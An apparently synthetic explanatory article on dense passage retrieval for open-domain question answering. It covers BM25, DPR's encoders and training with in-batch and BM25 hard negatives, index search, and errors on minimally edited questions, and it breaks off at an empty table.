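# Dense passage retrieval (DPR) and its errors on questions that differ slightly from training questions

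## Answering questions from a large text collection

Dense passage retrieval (DPR) searches a large text collection for the few passages that answer a question. One neural network converts the question into a list of numbers, a second network does the same for every passage, and the search returns the passages whose numbers best match the question's. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues at Facebook AI introduced DPR in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) as a replacement for keyword search in systems that answer factual questions.

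Such a system has to distinguish questions that are worded almost identically but have different answers. For the United States, the answer to "Who wrote the music for the national anthem?" is John Stafford Smith, while the answer to "Who wrote the lyrics for the national anthem?" is Francis Scott Key. If a search fetches the same passages for both questions, it may miss the second answer, because a passage about the composer need not mention Key. *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains this pair and many like it, such as where the Titanic's maiden voyage started (Southampton) and where it was headed (New York), or when Australia started using one-cent coins (1966) and when it stopped (1992). DPR does well on ordinary test questions, but when someone edits one of its training questions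 in this way, it often returns the passages for the original question.

### A retriever and a reader

In open-domain question answering, a system answers a question from a large collection of text without being told where the answer is. DPR uses English Wikipedia from December 2018, which Karpukhin and colleagues split into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each.

Most systems split the work into two steps, following a design that *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (Chen, Fisch and colleagues, 2017) applied to the whole of Wikipedia. A *retriever* first picks a handful of texts. In that paper, it was a keyword search that picked five articles out of some five million. A *reader*, a neural network that processes the question together with the retrieved text, then marks the stretch of words most likely to be the answer. The work is split because reading a passage closely with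 the question in hand is accurate but takes too much computation to repeat 21 million times per question. The retriever is cruder but much faster, and it cuts the collection down to perhaps 20 or 100 passages.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much harder the task becomes when the system has to find its own text. They used SQuAD, a set of questions that annotators wrote while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph. Their reading model produced the reference answer for 69.5% of questions when given the right paragraph, 49.4% when given only the right article, and 27.1% when the system had to search all of Wikipedia. Retrieval accounts for only part of that drop, since the five retrieved articles included the answer for 77.8% of questions. Chen and colleagues attributed much of the rest to sentences on the right topic that misled the model, and to SQuAD questions that are ambiguous without the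 paragraph.

Unlike a reading error, a retrieval error cannot be fixed by a better reader. A reader that copies its answer from the retrieved passages cannot answer correctly if none of them contains the answer. *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, 2019) therefore describes a fixed set of retrieved documents as "a strict upper-bound on task performance". The wrong passages can also mislead the reader. *Dense Hierarchical Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Who wrote the first declaration of human rights?", for which the reference answer is Cyrus, the Persian king. DPR returned passages about the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and John Peters Humphrey, who wrote its first draft. A reader given only those passages would probably answer "John Peters Humphrey".

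*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the current form of the design, retrieval-augmented generation, in which a large language model replaces the reader and writes an answer from the retrieved passages. The model may have learned the right answer in its own training, in which case it can give that answer even if the retriever returns the wrong passages. But language models also invent plausible answers, and developers add retrieval largely to prevent that.

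### Keyword search and its blind spot

The method that DPR set out to replace is BM25, a keyword formula that needs no training examples. It gives each passage a total made up of one weight for every question word that occurs in the passage. Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive it from a probabilistic model of relevance. In the form that Jurafsky and Martin use, the total for a question *q* and a passage *d* is

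$$\text{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\log\frac{N}{df_t}\cdot\frac{tf_{t,d}}{k\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{|d|_{\text{avg}}}\right)+tf_{t,d}}$$

Here *N* is the number of passages in the collection, *df* the number that contain the word *t*, and *tf* the number of times *t* occurs in this passage. The first factor gives rare words more weight. Among Shakespeare's 37 plays, "Romeo" occurs in one and has a weight of 1.57, using base-10 logarithms, while "sweet" occurs in all 37 and has a weight of zero. The second factor limits the effect of repetition, so a word never contributes its full weight, however often it occurs. With *k* set to 1 and a passage of average length, one occurrence contributes 0.5 of the word's weight, two contribute 0.67 and ten contribute 0.91. The setting *b* controls how much the formula marks down long passages for containing more words.

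Jurafsky and Martin illustrate keyword scoring with the query "sweet love" and four tiny documents: "Sweet sweet nurse! Love?", "Sweet sorrow", "How sweet is love?" and "Nurse!". Three of the four contain "sweet", so its weight is 0.125. Only two contain "love", so its weight is higher, at 0.301. With *k* at 1 and no correction for length, the first document scores 0.67 × 0.125 + 0.5 × 0.301, or about 0.23. "How sweet is love?" scores 0.21, "Sweet sorrow" scores 0.06, and "Nurse!" scores 0 because it shares no word with the query. BM25 is fast because it can skip documents like "Nurse!". An index lists the documents that contain each word, so the program scores only those listed under at least one of the query's words.

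BM25's reliance on exact words is also its weakness. The formula gives no credit for synonyms of the question's words, so the person asking has to guess which words the writer of the answer used. Specialists call this the vocabulary mismatch problem. Karpukhin and colleagues illustrate it with the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" and a passage saying that Sala Baker is best known for playing "the villain Sauron" in the film trilogy. The passage gets credit for "lord" and "rings", as thousands of others do, but none for "villain". Their second example asks for the body of water between England and Ireland. BM25's top result was a passage about the governing bodies of British cycling, which repeats "England" and "Ireland", while DPR found the passage on the Irish Sea.

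### Embeddings and BERT

DPR avoids the mismatch by comparing embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a neural network assigns to a text. Training adjusts the network so that texts that belong together have vectors that match well. Keyword search can also be described with vectors, but those have one position for every word in the vocabulary and are almost entirely zeros. DPR is called "dense" because its embeddings use all 768 of their positions, none of which stands for a single word such as "villain".

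The networks that produce DPR's embeddings start out as copies of BERT, a language model that Google researchers trained on a large body of unlabelled text. For each word or piece of a word in a text, BERT outputs a vector that depends on the surrounding words. It also outputs a vector for a marker at the start of the text, and DPR uses that vector as the embedding of the whole text.

General training on text is not enough to make a good retriever. Lee and colleagues tried embeddings from two language models older than BERT, adjusting only the question side for the task. Systems using these embeddings gave the reference answer to fewer than 5% of the test questions in Natural Questions (described below), compared with 26.5% for a system using BM25. A system using their own retriever, which they first trained to match sentences with the surrounding text, reached 33.3%. DPR learns to retrieve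 from pairs of questions and passages, so what it learns depends heavily on where those questions come from.

### Natural Questions

The main source is Natural Questions, a data set built at Google. In *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues started with anonymised queries of eight words or more that several people had typed into Google within a short time. They filtered out most queries that were not questions, and kept a question only if a Wikipedia page appeared in the first five search results. An annotator then read the question and the page and marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and any short answer within it. For "what color was john wilkes booth's hair", the long answer is a paragraph on the actor's looks and the short answer is "jet-black". Annotators found a long answer for 49% of the examples and a short or yes/no answer for 36%.

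In this original form, the system receives the right page along with the question, so it has nothing to retrieve. Lee and colleagues made the open version that DPR's developers adopted. They kept only questions with a short answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words) and removed the page, so the system must search all of Wikipedia. Because Google had kept the original test set hidden, Lee and colleagues used the original development set for testing and held out a tenth of the training questions for development. The open version has 79,168 training questions, 8,757 development questions and 3,610 test questions.

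The people who typed the questions in Natural Questions did not know the answers, so they could not borrow wording from the passages that contained them. SQuAD's annotators had the passage in front of them and reused its words, which favors keyword search methods such as BM25. This difference is large enough to change which retriever does better. On Natural Questions, DPR had an answer among its first 20 passages for 78.4% of test questions and BM25 for 59.1%; on SQuAD, BM25 led by 68.8% to 63.2%. Karpukhin and colleagues also suspect that DPR did worse on SQuAD because its questions come from only about 500 articles, which makes the training set lopsided. Natural Questions has a different bias, because Google's search engine chose the pages where annotators looked for answers.

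### Measuring retrieval and answers

The percentages in that comparison are *top-k accuracy*, the share of questions for which at least one of the first *k* retrieved passages contains an answer. Zhang and colleagues, among others, call it Recall@k. *Exact match*, which measures the whole system, is the share of questions for which the reader's answer is identical to a reference answer after light normalisation, such as lowercasing. The table covers four questions, with reference answers from Zhang and colleagues and invented ranks and reader's answers.

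| Question | Reference answer | Rank of first passage containing it | Reader's answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the lyrics for the national anthem? | Francis Scott Key | 1 | francis scott key | yes |
| When did Australia stop using one cent coins? | 1992 | 3 | 1966 | no |
| Where did season 3 of Jersey Shore take place? | Seaside Heights, New Jersey | 12 | Seaside Heights | no |
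| Who ruled the Holy Roman Empire in 1519? | Charles V | none in the first 100 | Maximilian I | no |

Top-1 accuracy is 25%, top-5 accuracy 50%, and both top-20 and top-100 accuracy 75%. Exact match is 25%.

Exact match is too strict on the third question, where most people would accept the reader's answer. Top-k accuracy can be too lenient, because it checks only whether the passage contains the answer's words. Lee and colleagues give the example of a question about the number of districts in Alabama, to which the answer is "seven". A passage that lists Alabama as one of seven states with a certain tax on food contains the right word but doesn't mention districts.

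Comparing the two measures gives a rough idea of where a system fails. On Natural Questions, DPR's first 100 passages contained an answer for 85.4% of test questions, but exact match for the full system was 41.5%. On ordinary questions, then, more errors arise after retrieval than during it, even allowing for passages that contain the answer by chance and correct answers that are marked wrong. Better retrieval still helped considerably, since exact match was 32.6% when the same type of reader used BM25's passages. For questions that differ from a training question by a word or two, however, Zhang and colleagues consider retrieval the bottleneck.

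### Two opposite demands

A retriever has to return the same passages when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, and different passages when the meaning changes. The number of changed words doesn't reliably show whether the meaning has changed. "Who wrote the music for the national anthem?" and "Who composed the tune of the national anthem?" differ in three words but have the same answer. Replacing only the word "music" with "lyrics" in the first question changes the answer.

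BM25 handles rewordings poorly, for the reasons given above, but it has some built-in protection against confusing similar questions. The words shared by the music and lyrics questions add the same amount to a passage's score for each question, so any difference comes from the weights of "music" and "lyrics" in that passage. A passage that contains "lyrics" but not "music" will always score higher for the lyrics question. Embeddings don't guarantee this. Training a network to match "bad guy" with "villain" helps with rewordings, but "music" and "lyrics" are also related, so the network may give them similar embeddings too.

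Early dense retrievers already had trouble telling similar names and titles apart. Asked when *Diary of a Wimpy Kid: Double Down* came out, the system of Lee and colleagues gave the publication date of an earlier book in the series, while a system using BM25 gave the correct date. Asked who plays Thoros of Myr in *Game of Thrones*, DPR returned a passage about a Norwegian actor who had played the explorer Thor Heyerdahl. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that DPR may lack the capacity to represent important phrases that occur rarely. This could well explain the Thoros of Myr error, but it is a less convincing explanation for confusing "music" with "lyrics" or "start" with "stop", since these are all common words.

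## How DPR encodes and searches

DPR does most of its work before anyone asks a question. It embeds every passage of Wikipedia in advance and stores the results.

### Preparing the passages

Karpukhin and colleagues cleaned the Wikipedia dump of 20 December 2018 with code from Chen and colleagues' system. The code keeps each article's running text and drops tables, lists and infoboxes (the summary panels beside articles), so DPR cannot find an answer that appears only in a table. In early trials, splitting the text into 100-word blocks gave better retrieval and better answers than using natural paragraphs, and overlapping the blocks did not help.

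A block from the middle of an article may refer to its subject only as "he" or "the song". Karpukhin and colleagues put the article's title in front of every block, which supplies the missing name.

### Two encoders

When someone asks, "Who wrote the lyrics for the national anthem?", one BERT network embeds the question. A second has already embedded the passages. Both are the smaller "base" version of BERT, which has about 110 million parameters, and both ignore capitalization. They start out identical, but training changes them independently. DPR keeps only the vector for the marker at the start of each text, so the eight-word question and a 100-word passage both become 768 numbers.

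Using two separate networks may have reduced DPR's accuracy. *Exploring Dual Encoder Architectures for Question Answering* (Dong, Ni and colleagues, 2022) compared separate encoders with a single encoder for both questions and passages. On the development questions of Natural Questions, top-20 accuracy was 77.0% with the single encoder and 73.2% with separate ones. In a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings from the separate encoders, questions and answers formed two disjoint groups. Sharing only the final layer merged the groups and raised accuracy to 76.4%. The encoders in this study came from T5, a different language model from DPR's, and had a final layer that DPR lacks, so the loss for DPR could be larger or smaller.

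### The score

DPR scores a passage *p* for a question *q* by taking the inner product of their embeddings. It multiplies the first number of one by the first number of the other, does the same for the remaining 767 positions, and adds up the results:

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{768}E_Q(q)_i\,E_P(p)_i$$

Here *E_Q* is the question encoder and *E_P* the passage encoder. The example below uses invented embeddings of three numbers. If the lyrics question has the embedding (2, 1, 2) and a passage about Francis Scott Key has (3, 1, 2), the score is 2×3 + 1×1 + 2×2 = 11. The table gives the scores of three passages for this question and for the question about who wrote the music. The last column shows what happens if the encoder places the music question too close to the lyrics question.

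| Passage | Embedding | Lyrics question (2, 1, 2) | Music question (2, 2, 1) | Music question, badly placed (2, 1.4, 1.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francis Scott Key | (3, 1, 2) | 11 | 10 | 10.6 |
| John Stafford Smith | (3, 2, 1) | 10 | 11 | 10.4 |
| Irish Sea | (−1, 2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

The passages on Key and Smith have the same first number, so their order depends only on the question's second and third numbers, and Key's passage comes first whenever the third is larger. In the last column, the encoder has moved the music question in the right direction, but not far enough to change the order, so DPR returns the passage on Key, the lyricist, first for a question about the composer. The Irish Sea passage stays far behind in every column. An encoder can be very good at finding the right topic and still put the passages on that topic in the wrong order.

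The inner product also depends on the vectors' lengths. Doubling every number in a passage's embedding doubles its score for every question. Cosine similarity, a common alternative, removes this effect by first scaling all vectors to the same length, but Karpukhin and colleagues found that it worked less well. Ranking by straight-line distance between the embeddings did about as well as the inner product, with a top-20 accuracy of 76.1% on development questions, compared with 78.1% for the inner product.

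### What DPR gains and loses by embedding passages in advance

Karpukhin and colleagues needed a score they call decomposable, meaning that one part uses only the question, another uses only the passage, and a fast operation combines the two. Embedding the 21 million passages took them about 8.8 hours on eight GPUs, or roughly 660 passages a second. A cross-encoder, which reads the question and a passage together, would need at least that much work to score all the passages for each new question. DPR embeds the passages once, and each question then requires only one run of the question encoder and a search through the stored embeddings.

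In exchange, DPR gives up any comparison between the words of the question and the words of the passage. A network that reads both texts together can check whether the passage names the writer of the anthem's words or only the composer of its tune. DPR's passage encoder produces its 768 numbers without access to the question, so the same embedding of a passage about Key has to serve questions about his birthplace, his profession and his poem. If that embedding barely distinguishes writing lyrics from composing music, DPR can't recover the difference when it searches, however the question is worded.

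DPR's reader compares the question word by word with only the passages that the retriever has found. It scores each passage for relevance, then extracts the best-scoring stretch of words from the top passage. It can process 100 passages in about 20 milliseconds on one GPU.

### Whether 768 numbers are enough

It would be natural to blame DPR's confusions on a lack of room in the embeddings. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that an embedding of a given size cannot produce every possible list of results. Suppose that for every set of *k* passages out of *n*, some question should rank exactly those *k* first, with a gap of at least 2γ between the lowest score in the set and the highest score outside it. If all vectors have length 1, the number of dimensions *d* must satisfy

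$$d\;\ge\;\frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

The reason is that each set needs its own question vector, these vectors must lie at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number fit on a sphere. If γ is 0.1, a value Weller and colleagues consider typical, a collection of DPR's size needs at least 14 dimensions for all pairs of passages and at least 552 for all sets of 100.

These are minimum requirements, and more is needed in practice. Weller and colleagues also adjusted the vectors directly, without encoders, until every pair of passages had a question that retrieved it. They added passages until this failed, repeated the test for several small embedding sizes, and extrapolated the trend to larger ones. At 768 dimensions, the estimated limit is 1.7 million passages, far below DPR's 21 million.

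But a retriever for factual questions doesn't need to be able to rank every possible pair of passages first, such as the passages on Key and the Irish Sea. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) studied how large the gap between the scores of relevant and irrelevant passages can be. If each question has at most *k* relevant passages out of *n*, the number of dimensions needed for a nearly optimal gap grows no faster than *k* log *n*. Going from one million passages to 21 million increases log *n* by only about a fifth. The theorem doesn't specify the constant factor, so it doesn't prove that 768 dimensions suffice for DPR. Bangachev and colleagues also found that a different training objective from the one Weller and colleagues used reached a positive gap in far fewer dimensions, which suggests that the limit of 1.7 million partly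 reflects the choice of objective.

Learning to encode questions may be a harder problem than having enough dimensions. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that dense retrievers often perform far below what their document vectors would allow on realistic benchmarks. Question vectors that would retrieve the right documents exist, but the question encoder doesn't produce them. The paper also proves that for some retrieval tasks, finding a good encoder is hard for a class of learning methods that includes common forms of gradient-based training. It didn't test music and lyrics questions, but its results make a shortage of dimensions an unlikely main cause of DPR's trouble with them.

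### Searching the index

Once DPR has embedded the question, it must find which of the 21 million passage embeddings have the highest inner products with the question embedding. Computing all the inner products takes about 16 billion multiplications. *Efficient Passage Retrieval with Hashing for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021) reports that this exhaustive search takes 457 milliseconds per question and that the passage embeddings occupy 64.6 gigabytes of memory.

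Karpukhin and colleagues used a faster, approximate search from FAISS, Facebook's open-source library for searching vectors. *Efficient and robust approximate nearest neighbor search* (Malkov and Yashunin, 2016) describes the method, called HNSW, which links each passage to others nearby and arranges the links in layers. The bottom layer contains every passage, and each higher layer contains a random selection from the one below, so links in the upper layers span longer distances. A search starts at the top and keeps moving to whichever linked passage is closest to the question. When no link leads closer, it continues from the same passage one layer down. On the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the best candidates and follows their links. It stops when the list is full and the nearest unexplored candidate is farther from the question than every passage on the list. DPR used 512 neighbours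 per passage and a search depth of 128.

This method looks for short distances, while DPR wants high inner products. Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The Faiss library*, give a conversion that makes the two equivalent. Choose a number α at least as large as the length of the longest passage vector, append a zero to the question vector *x*, and append √(α² − ‖*y*‖²) to each passage vector *y*. The squared distance between the extended vectors *x′* and *y′* is then

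$$\|x'-y'\|^2=\|x\|^2+\alpha^2-2\,x^{\top}y$$

For a given question, the first two terms are the same for every passage, so the nearest passage has the highest inner product.

An approximate search can stop too early and miss the best passage, but this rarely matters for DPR. In *Efficient Passage Retrieval with Hashing for Open-domain Question Answering*, switching from exhaustive search to HNSW on Natural Questions cut the time per question from 457 to 1.8 milliseconds and changed top-1 accuracy from 46.0% to 45.7% and top-20 accuracy from 78.4% to 78.8%. So on ordinary questions, nearly all of DPR's retrieval errors come from the embeddings. The main drawback of HNSW is memory use, because its links bring the index to 151 gigabytes.

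The same paper tests how much precision the embeddings need. Its retriever, a retrained version of DPR, stores only whether each of a passage's 768 numbers is positive or negative, which shrinks the index to 2 gigabytes. It picks 1,000 candidates using a similarly reduced question embedding, then ranks them using the full question embedding. Top-20 accuracy barely changed, at 77.9%, but top-1 accuracy fell to 41.1%. Coarse embeddings seem to be precise enough to get an answer into the first 20 passages, but less reliable for ranking the best passage first.

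### Running costs

Karpukhin and colleagues found that DPR processed 995 questions a second on one server, returning 100 passages for each. BM25 processed 23.7 questions a second per processor thread. The comparison overstates DPR's speed advantage because DPR's index was in memory while BM25 read from files, and a server can run many BM25 threads at once.

Setting up DPR takes much longer than setting up a keyword index. Embedding the passages took 8.8 hours, and building the FAISS index took another 8.5 hours on a single server, while a keyword index of the same passages took about 30 minutes. Retraining the passage encoder means embedding all 21 million passages again, because the old embeddings no longer fit the new encoder. Retraining only the question encoder avoids this, but any distinctions missing from the passage embeddings stay missing. Adding new passages is easier, since DPR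 can embed them and link them into the existing graph, although Douze and colleagues note that FAISS cannot delete passages from an HNSW index.

### The results of 2020

Karpukhin and colleagues tested DPR on five sets of questions. Besides Natural Questions and SQuAD, they used TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions from the web; WebQuestions, whose questions come from Google's search suggestions; and CuratedTREC, a small set drawn mostly from a long-running question-answering competition. They trained one version of DPR on each set, and another on the four sets other than SQuAD together.

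Ma, Sun and colleagues (2021) later repeated the tests in *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever*, using the released models and their own search software. Their DPR scores almost matched the originals, but their BM25 scores were higher than the originals on every data set. They could not find out why, because the code behind the original BM25 results was not public. The table shows top-20 accuracy in percent. The hybrid in the last column ranks passages by a weighted sum of the BM25 score and the score from the combined version of DPR.

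| Data set | BM25, original | BM25, Ma and colleagues | DPR, trained on this set | DPR, combined training | Hybrid, Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 59.1 | 62.9 | 78.4 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| TriviaQA | 66.9 | 76.4 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 82.6 |
| WebQuestions | 55.0 | 62.4 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 77.1 |
| CuratedTREC | 70.9 | 80.7 | 79.8 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| SQuAD | 68.8 | 71.1 | 63.2 | 51.6 | 75.1 |

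After the correction, DPR still has a large lead over BM25 on Natural Questions, but its lead on TriviaQA shrinks from 12.5 points to 3. On CuratedTREC, the version trained on that set's 1,125 usable questions falls slightly behind BM25. On SQuAD, where the questions reuse wording from the passages, DPR scores below BM25 in both studies.

DPR trained only on Natural Questions generalized to other datasets, reaching 69.9% on WebQuestions and 86.3% on CuratedTREC. Both results were above even the higher BM25 scores.

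The two studies got different results from combining DPR with BM25. In the original tests, adding BM25 to the version trained on Natural Questions lowered its top-20 accuracy on that set from 78.4% to 76.6%. Ma and colleagues found gains on all five sets, statistically significant on all but CuratedTREC, possibly because their BM25 was stronger. They also found that the top 20 passages from DPR and BM25 hardly overlap, with typically only two or three in common on Natural Questions, so each method can supply answers that the other misses.

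Better retrieval did not always lead to better answers. The full system reached 41.5% exact match on Natural Questions, above the previous best of 40.4%. Ma and colleagues got 41.2% with the same models and 36.3% with passages from their stronger BM25. Their hybrid put an answer among the first 20 passages more often than DPR did, but exact match stayed at 41.2%. Changing only how the system chose among candidate answers raised it to 44.0%. A larger model that wrote its answers from the retrieved passages soon reached 51.4%, so the 2020 score reflects the limits of the reader of the time as much as those of DPR.

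## How DPR is trained on Natural Questions

DPR's encoders learn from examples that each consist of a question, one passage that answers it and several that do not. Natural Questions contains questions, answers and annotated web pages, but not the 100-word passages that DPR searches. Karpukhin and colleagues therefore had to convert the annotations before training.

### From annotated pages to training examples

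For each training question, Karpukhin and colleagues searched their Wikipedia collection for the block that matched the text the annotator had marked, and used that block as the question's positive passage. They dropped questions with no match, which left 58,880 of the 79,168, or 74%.

They attribute the failed matches to differences between versions of Wikipedia and to the way they processed the text. The processing may well account for most of them, because DPR's cleaning code removes tables and lists. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 26% of the long answers in Natural Questions are tables, lists or parts of these. The share of questions lost is also 26%, but the similarity could be partly a coincidence, because the first figure covers every long answer in the original data set, including many that the open version leaves out.

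The test questions don't go through this filter. All 3,610 remain in the test because top-k accuracy requires only a reference answer. Zhang and colleagues list a matching passage for only 1,766 of them. For the others, DPR has to find the answer in a passage other than the one the annotator marked, if the collection contains such a passage.

TriviaQA, WebQuestions and CuratedTREC have no usable annotated passages, so Karpukhin and colleagues used the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer as the positive passage. They dropped the question if none of the first 100 passages contained it. A passage chosen this way may contain the answer only by chance. To measure how much this matters, they trained DPR on Natural Questions with positive passages chosen by BM25 instead of annotated ones. Top-20 accuracy on the development questions fell from 78.1% to 77.1%, and top-1 accuracy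 from 44.9% to 43.9%, so DPR can evidently tolerate some wrong positives.

### The loss

Training adjusts the encoders to reduce a loss, a number that is small when the positive passage scores well above the negatives. For a question *q* with positive passage *p*⁺ and negative passages *p*₁⁻ to *p*ₙ⁻, DPR's loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}+\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{\text{sim}(q,p_j^-)}}$$

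Here sim is the score, as before, and *n* is the number of negatives. The exponentials make the scores positive, and dividing each by their sum makes them add up to 1. The fraction is therefore the probability that the model assigns to the positive passage among the *n* + 1 passages. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0.

Suppose the positive passage scores 5 and two negatives score 3 and 1. The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 2.7, so the positive passage's share of their sum is 148.4 / 171.2, or 0.867. The loss is −log 0.867, about 0.14. If the scores of the positive passage and the first negative were swapped, the positive passage's share would be 0.117 and the loss 2.14. The loss depends only on the gaps between scores, since adding the same amount to all three leaves the shares unchanged.

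The gradient of the loss shows how each embedding should change. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training moves the opposite way. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Deep Contrastive Learning Batch Size under Memory Limited Setup*, derive it for this type of loss. For the question embedding, it is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial E_Q(q)}=\sum_{j}\pi_j\,E_P(p_j)-E_P(p^+)$$

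where the sum runs over all the passages, including the positive one, and π*ⱼ* is the share of passage *j*. A training step moves the question towards its positive passage and away from the average of all the passages, weighted by their shares. In the example, the negative that scored 3 has a share of 0.117 and the one that scored 1 has a share of 0.016, so the first influences the step about seven times as much.

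Such a step can correct the error in the earlier example of the anthem questions. The encoder had placed the music question at (2, 1.4, 1.6), where the passage on Francis Scott Key scored 10.6 and the correct passage, on John Stafford Smith, scored 10.4. If Key's passage is among the negatives, the shares are 0.55 for Key and 0.45 for Smith. The loss is 0.80, and the downhill direction is (0, 0.55, −0.55). Moving the question half that far puts it at about (2, 1.7, 1.3), where Smith's passage scores 10.7 and Key's scores 10.3.

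If the only negative is the passage on the Irish Sea, which scores 0.8, Smith's share is already 0.9999. The loss is about 0.00007, and the step is too small to move the question noticeably, so Key's passage still ranks ahead of Smith's in the full collection. DPR learns to separate two passages for a question only if training compares them.

These examples move the embedding directly, but real training can only change the encoder's weights. All questions share those weights, so an update for one question also shifts the embeddings of others.

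### In-batch negatives

Ideally, the loss would include all 21 million passages, but embedding them at every step would take far too long. Karpukhin and colleagues instead process the questions in batches and use each question's positive passage as a negative for all the others. These *in-batch negatives* require no extra encoding. If **Q** is the matrix of the *B* question embeddings in a batch and **P** the matrix of their *B* positive passages, one multiplication gives all the scores:

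$$\mathbf{S}=\mathbf{Q}\mathbf{P}^{\top}$$

Row *i* of **S** contains the scores of all *B* passages for question *i*. The diagonal entry is the positive passage's score, and the other *B* − 1 entries are the negatives' scores. With a batch of 128, the encoders process 128 questions and 128 passages, and the loss uses 128 × 128 = 16,384 scores. The table shows an invented batch of three, with the positive passages in bold. The anthem questions are now well placed, and the Irish Sea question has the embedding (−1, 3, 0).

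| Question | Key | Smith | Irish Sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the lyrics for the national anthem? | **11** | 10 | 0 |
| Who wrote the music for the national anthem? | 10 | **11** | 2 |
| What is the body of water between England and Ireland? | 0 | 3 | **7** |

The losses for the three rows are about 0.31, 0.31 and 0.02. Nearly all the training signal comes from the two anthem questions, because each one's passage also scores highly for the other. Without the music question and its passage in the batch, the loss for the lyrics question would drop to about 0.00002.

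Two such questions rarely appear in the same batch. Even if both anthem questions were in the training set, they would share a random batch of 128 only about once in every 460 passes through the data, and DPR is trained for only 40 passes. Most in-batch negatives, like the passage on the Irish Sea, are about unrelated topics.

The passage encoder learns from the same scores. A training step moves each passage's embedding towards the question it answers and away from the other questions in the batch. The embedding moves away most strongly from questions that score highly with the passage.

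### Hard negatives from BM25

Karpukhin and colleagues also added one hard negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that doesn't contain the answer. For the lyrics question, this might be a passage about the anthem's tune that never mentions Key. Each added passage also serves as a negative for the other questions in the batch, so each of the 128 questions has 255 negatives: 127 positives from other questions and 128 passages from BM25.

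Checking for the answer's words is a crude way to choose negatives. It excludes a passage that mentions Key only in passing, which could have been a useful negative, and it keeps as a negative a passage that gives the right answer in different words.

The table shows how the choice of negatives affected percent accuracy on the Natural Questions development questions. "Gold" passages are the positives of other training questions. Each question had its own negatives in the first three rows, while questions in the same batch shared negatives in the rest.

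| Negatives per question | Shared in batch | Top-5 | Top-20 | Top-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 random | no | 47.0 | 64.3 | 77.8 |
| 7 from BM25 | no | 50.0 | 63.3 | 74.8 |
| 7 gold | no | 42.6 | 63.1 | 78.3 |
| 7 gold | yes | 51.1 | 69.1 | 80.8 |
| 31 gold | yes | 52.1 | 70.8 | 82.1 |
| 127 gold | yes | 55.8 | 73.0 | 83.1 |
| 31 gold + 32 from BM25 | yes | 65.0 | 77.3 | 84.4 |
| 31 gold + 64 from BM25 | yes | 64.5 | 76.4 | 84.0 |
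| 127 gold + 128 from BM25 | yes | 65.8 | 78.0 | 84.9 |

Adding BM25 negatives helped more than enlarging the batch. A batch of 32 with one BM25 negative per question reached a top-20 accuracy of 77.3%, compared with 73.0% for a batch of 128 without BM25 negatives, even though each question had half as many negatives. At a batch size of 128, adding one BM25 negative per question raised top-5 accuracy by 10 points but top-100 accuracy by less than 2. The BM25 negatives mainly improved the ranking of passages that DPR could already find, which is also the improvement required for the anthem questions. Adding a second BM25 negative per question did not help further.

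It is less clear why using the gold passages of the seven other questions in the batch as negatives worked so much better than drawing seven gold passages from the whole training set. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that sharing passages within the batch creates more training pairs, but each question is compared with seven negatives either way. Another possible reason is that each shared negative is also the positive passage for another question in the same step. Training pulls it towards that question while pushing it away from the others, but only pushes away negatives from outside the batch.

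A larger batch averages each update over more questions and gives each question more negatives. Gao and colleagues separated these effects while looking for a way to train DPR on a single GPU. Their method computes all the embeddings in a batch, works out the gradient for each embedding, and then runs the encoders again on a few texts at a time to update the weights. The result is mathematically the same as processing the whole batch at once, and the method let them train DPR in 31 hours on one consumer graphics card.

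With batches of 8, top-20 accuracy on the test questions was 71.9%. Combining 16 such batches into one update, without sharing negatives among them, raised it to 77.2%. A single batch of 128, with negatives shared among all its questions, reached 79.3%. Averaging over more questions therefore added about 5 points, and the additional negatives added about 2. For top-5 accuracy, the two effects were nearly equal, at 5.0 and 4.3 points. A batch of 512 raised top-20 accuracy only slightly, to 79.9%.

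### Number of examples, loss function and settings

Karpukhin and colleagues found that 1,000 training questions were enough for DPR to beat BM25 on the development set, and that accuracy kept rising as they added the rest. Their BM25 was weaker than the one Ma and colleagues later ran, so DPR may need somewhat more questions to beat the stronger version. Even so, BERT's pretraining must already provide much of what retrieval requires, since 1,000 questions can cover only a tiny part of Wikipedia's topics.

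The exact form of the loss matters less than the negatives. Karpukhin and colleagues also tried the triplet loss, which compares the positive passage with one negative at a time:

$$L_{\text{triplet}}=\max\left(0,\;1-\text{sim}(q,p^+)+\text{sim}(q,p^-)\right)$$

This loss is zero when the positive passage outscores the negative passage by at least 1. The table gives accuracy on the development questions for both losses, using either the inner product or straight-line distance as the score.

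| Score | Loss | Top-1 | Top-5 | Top-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
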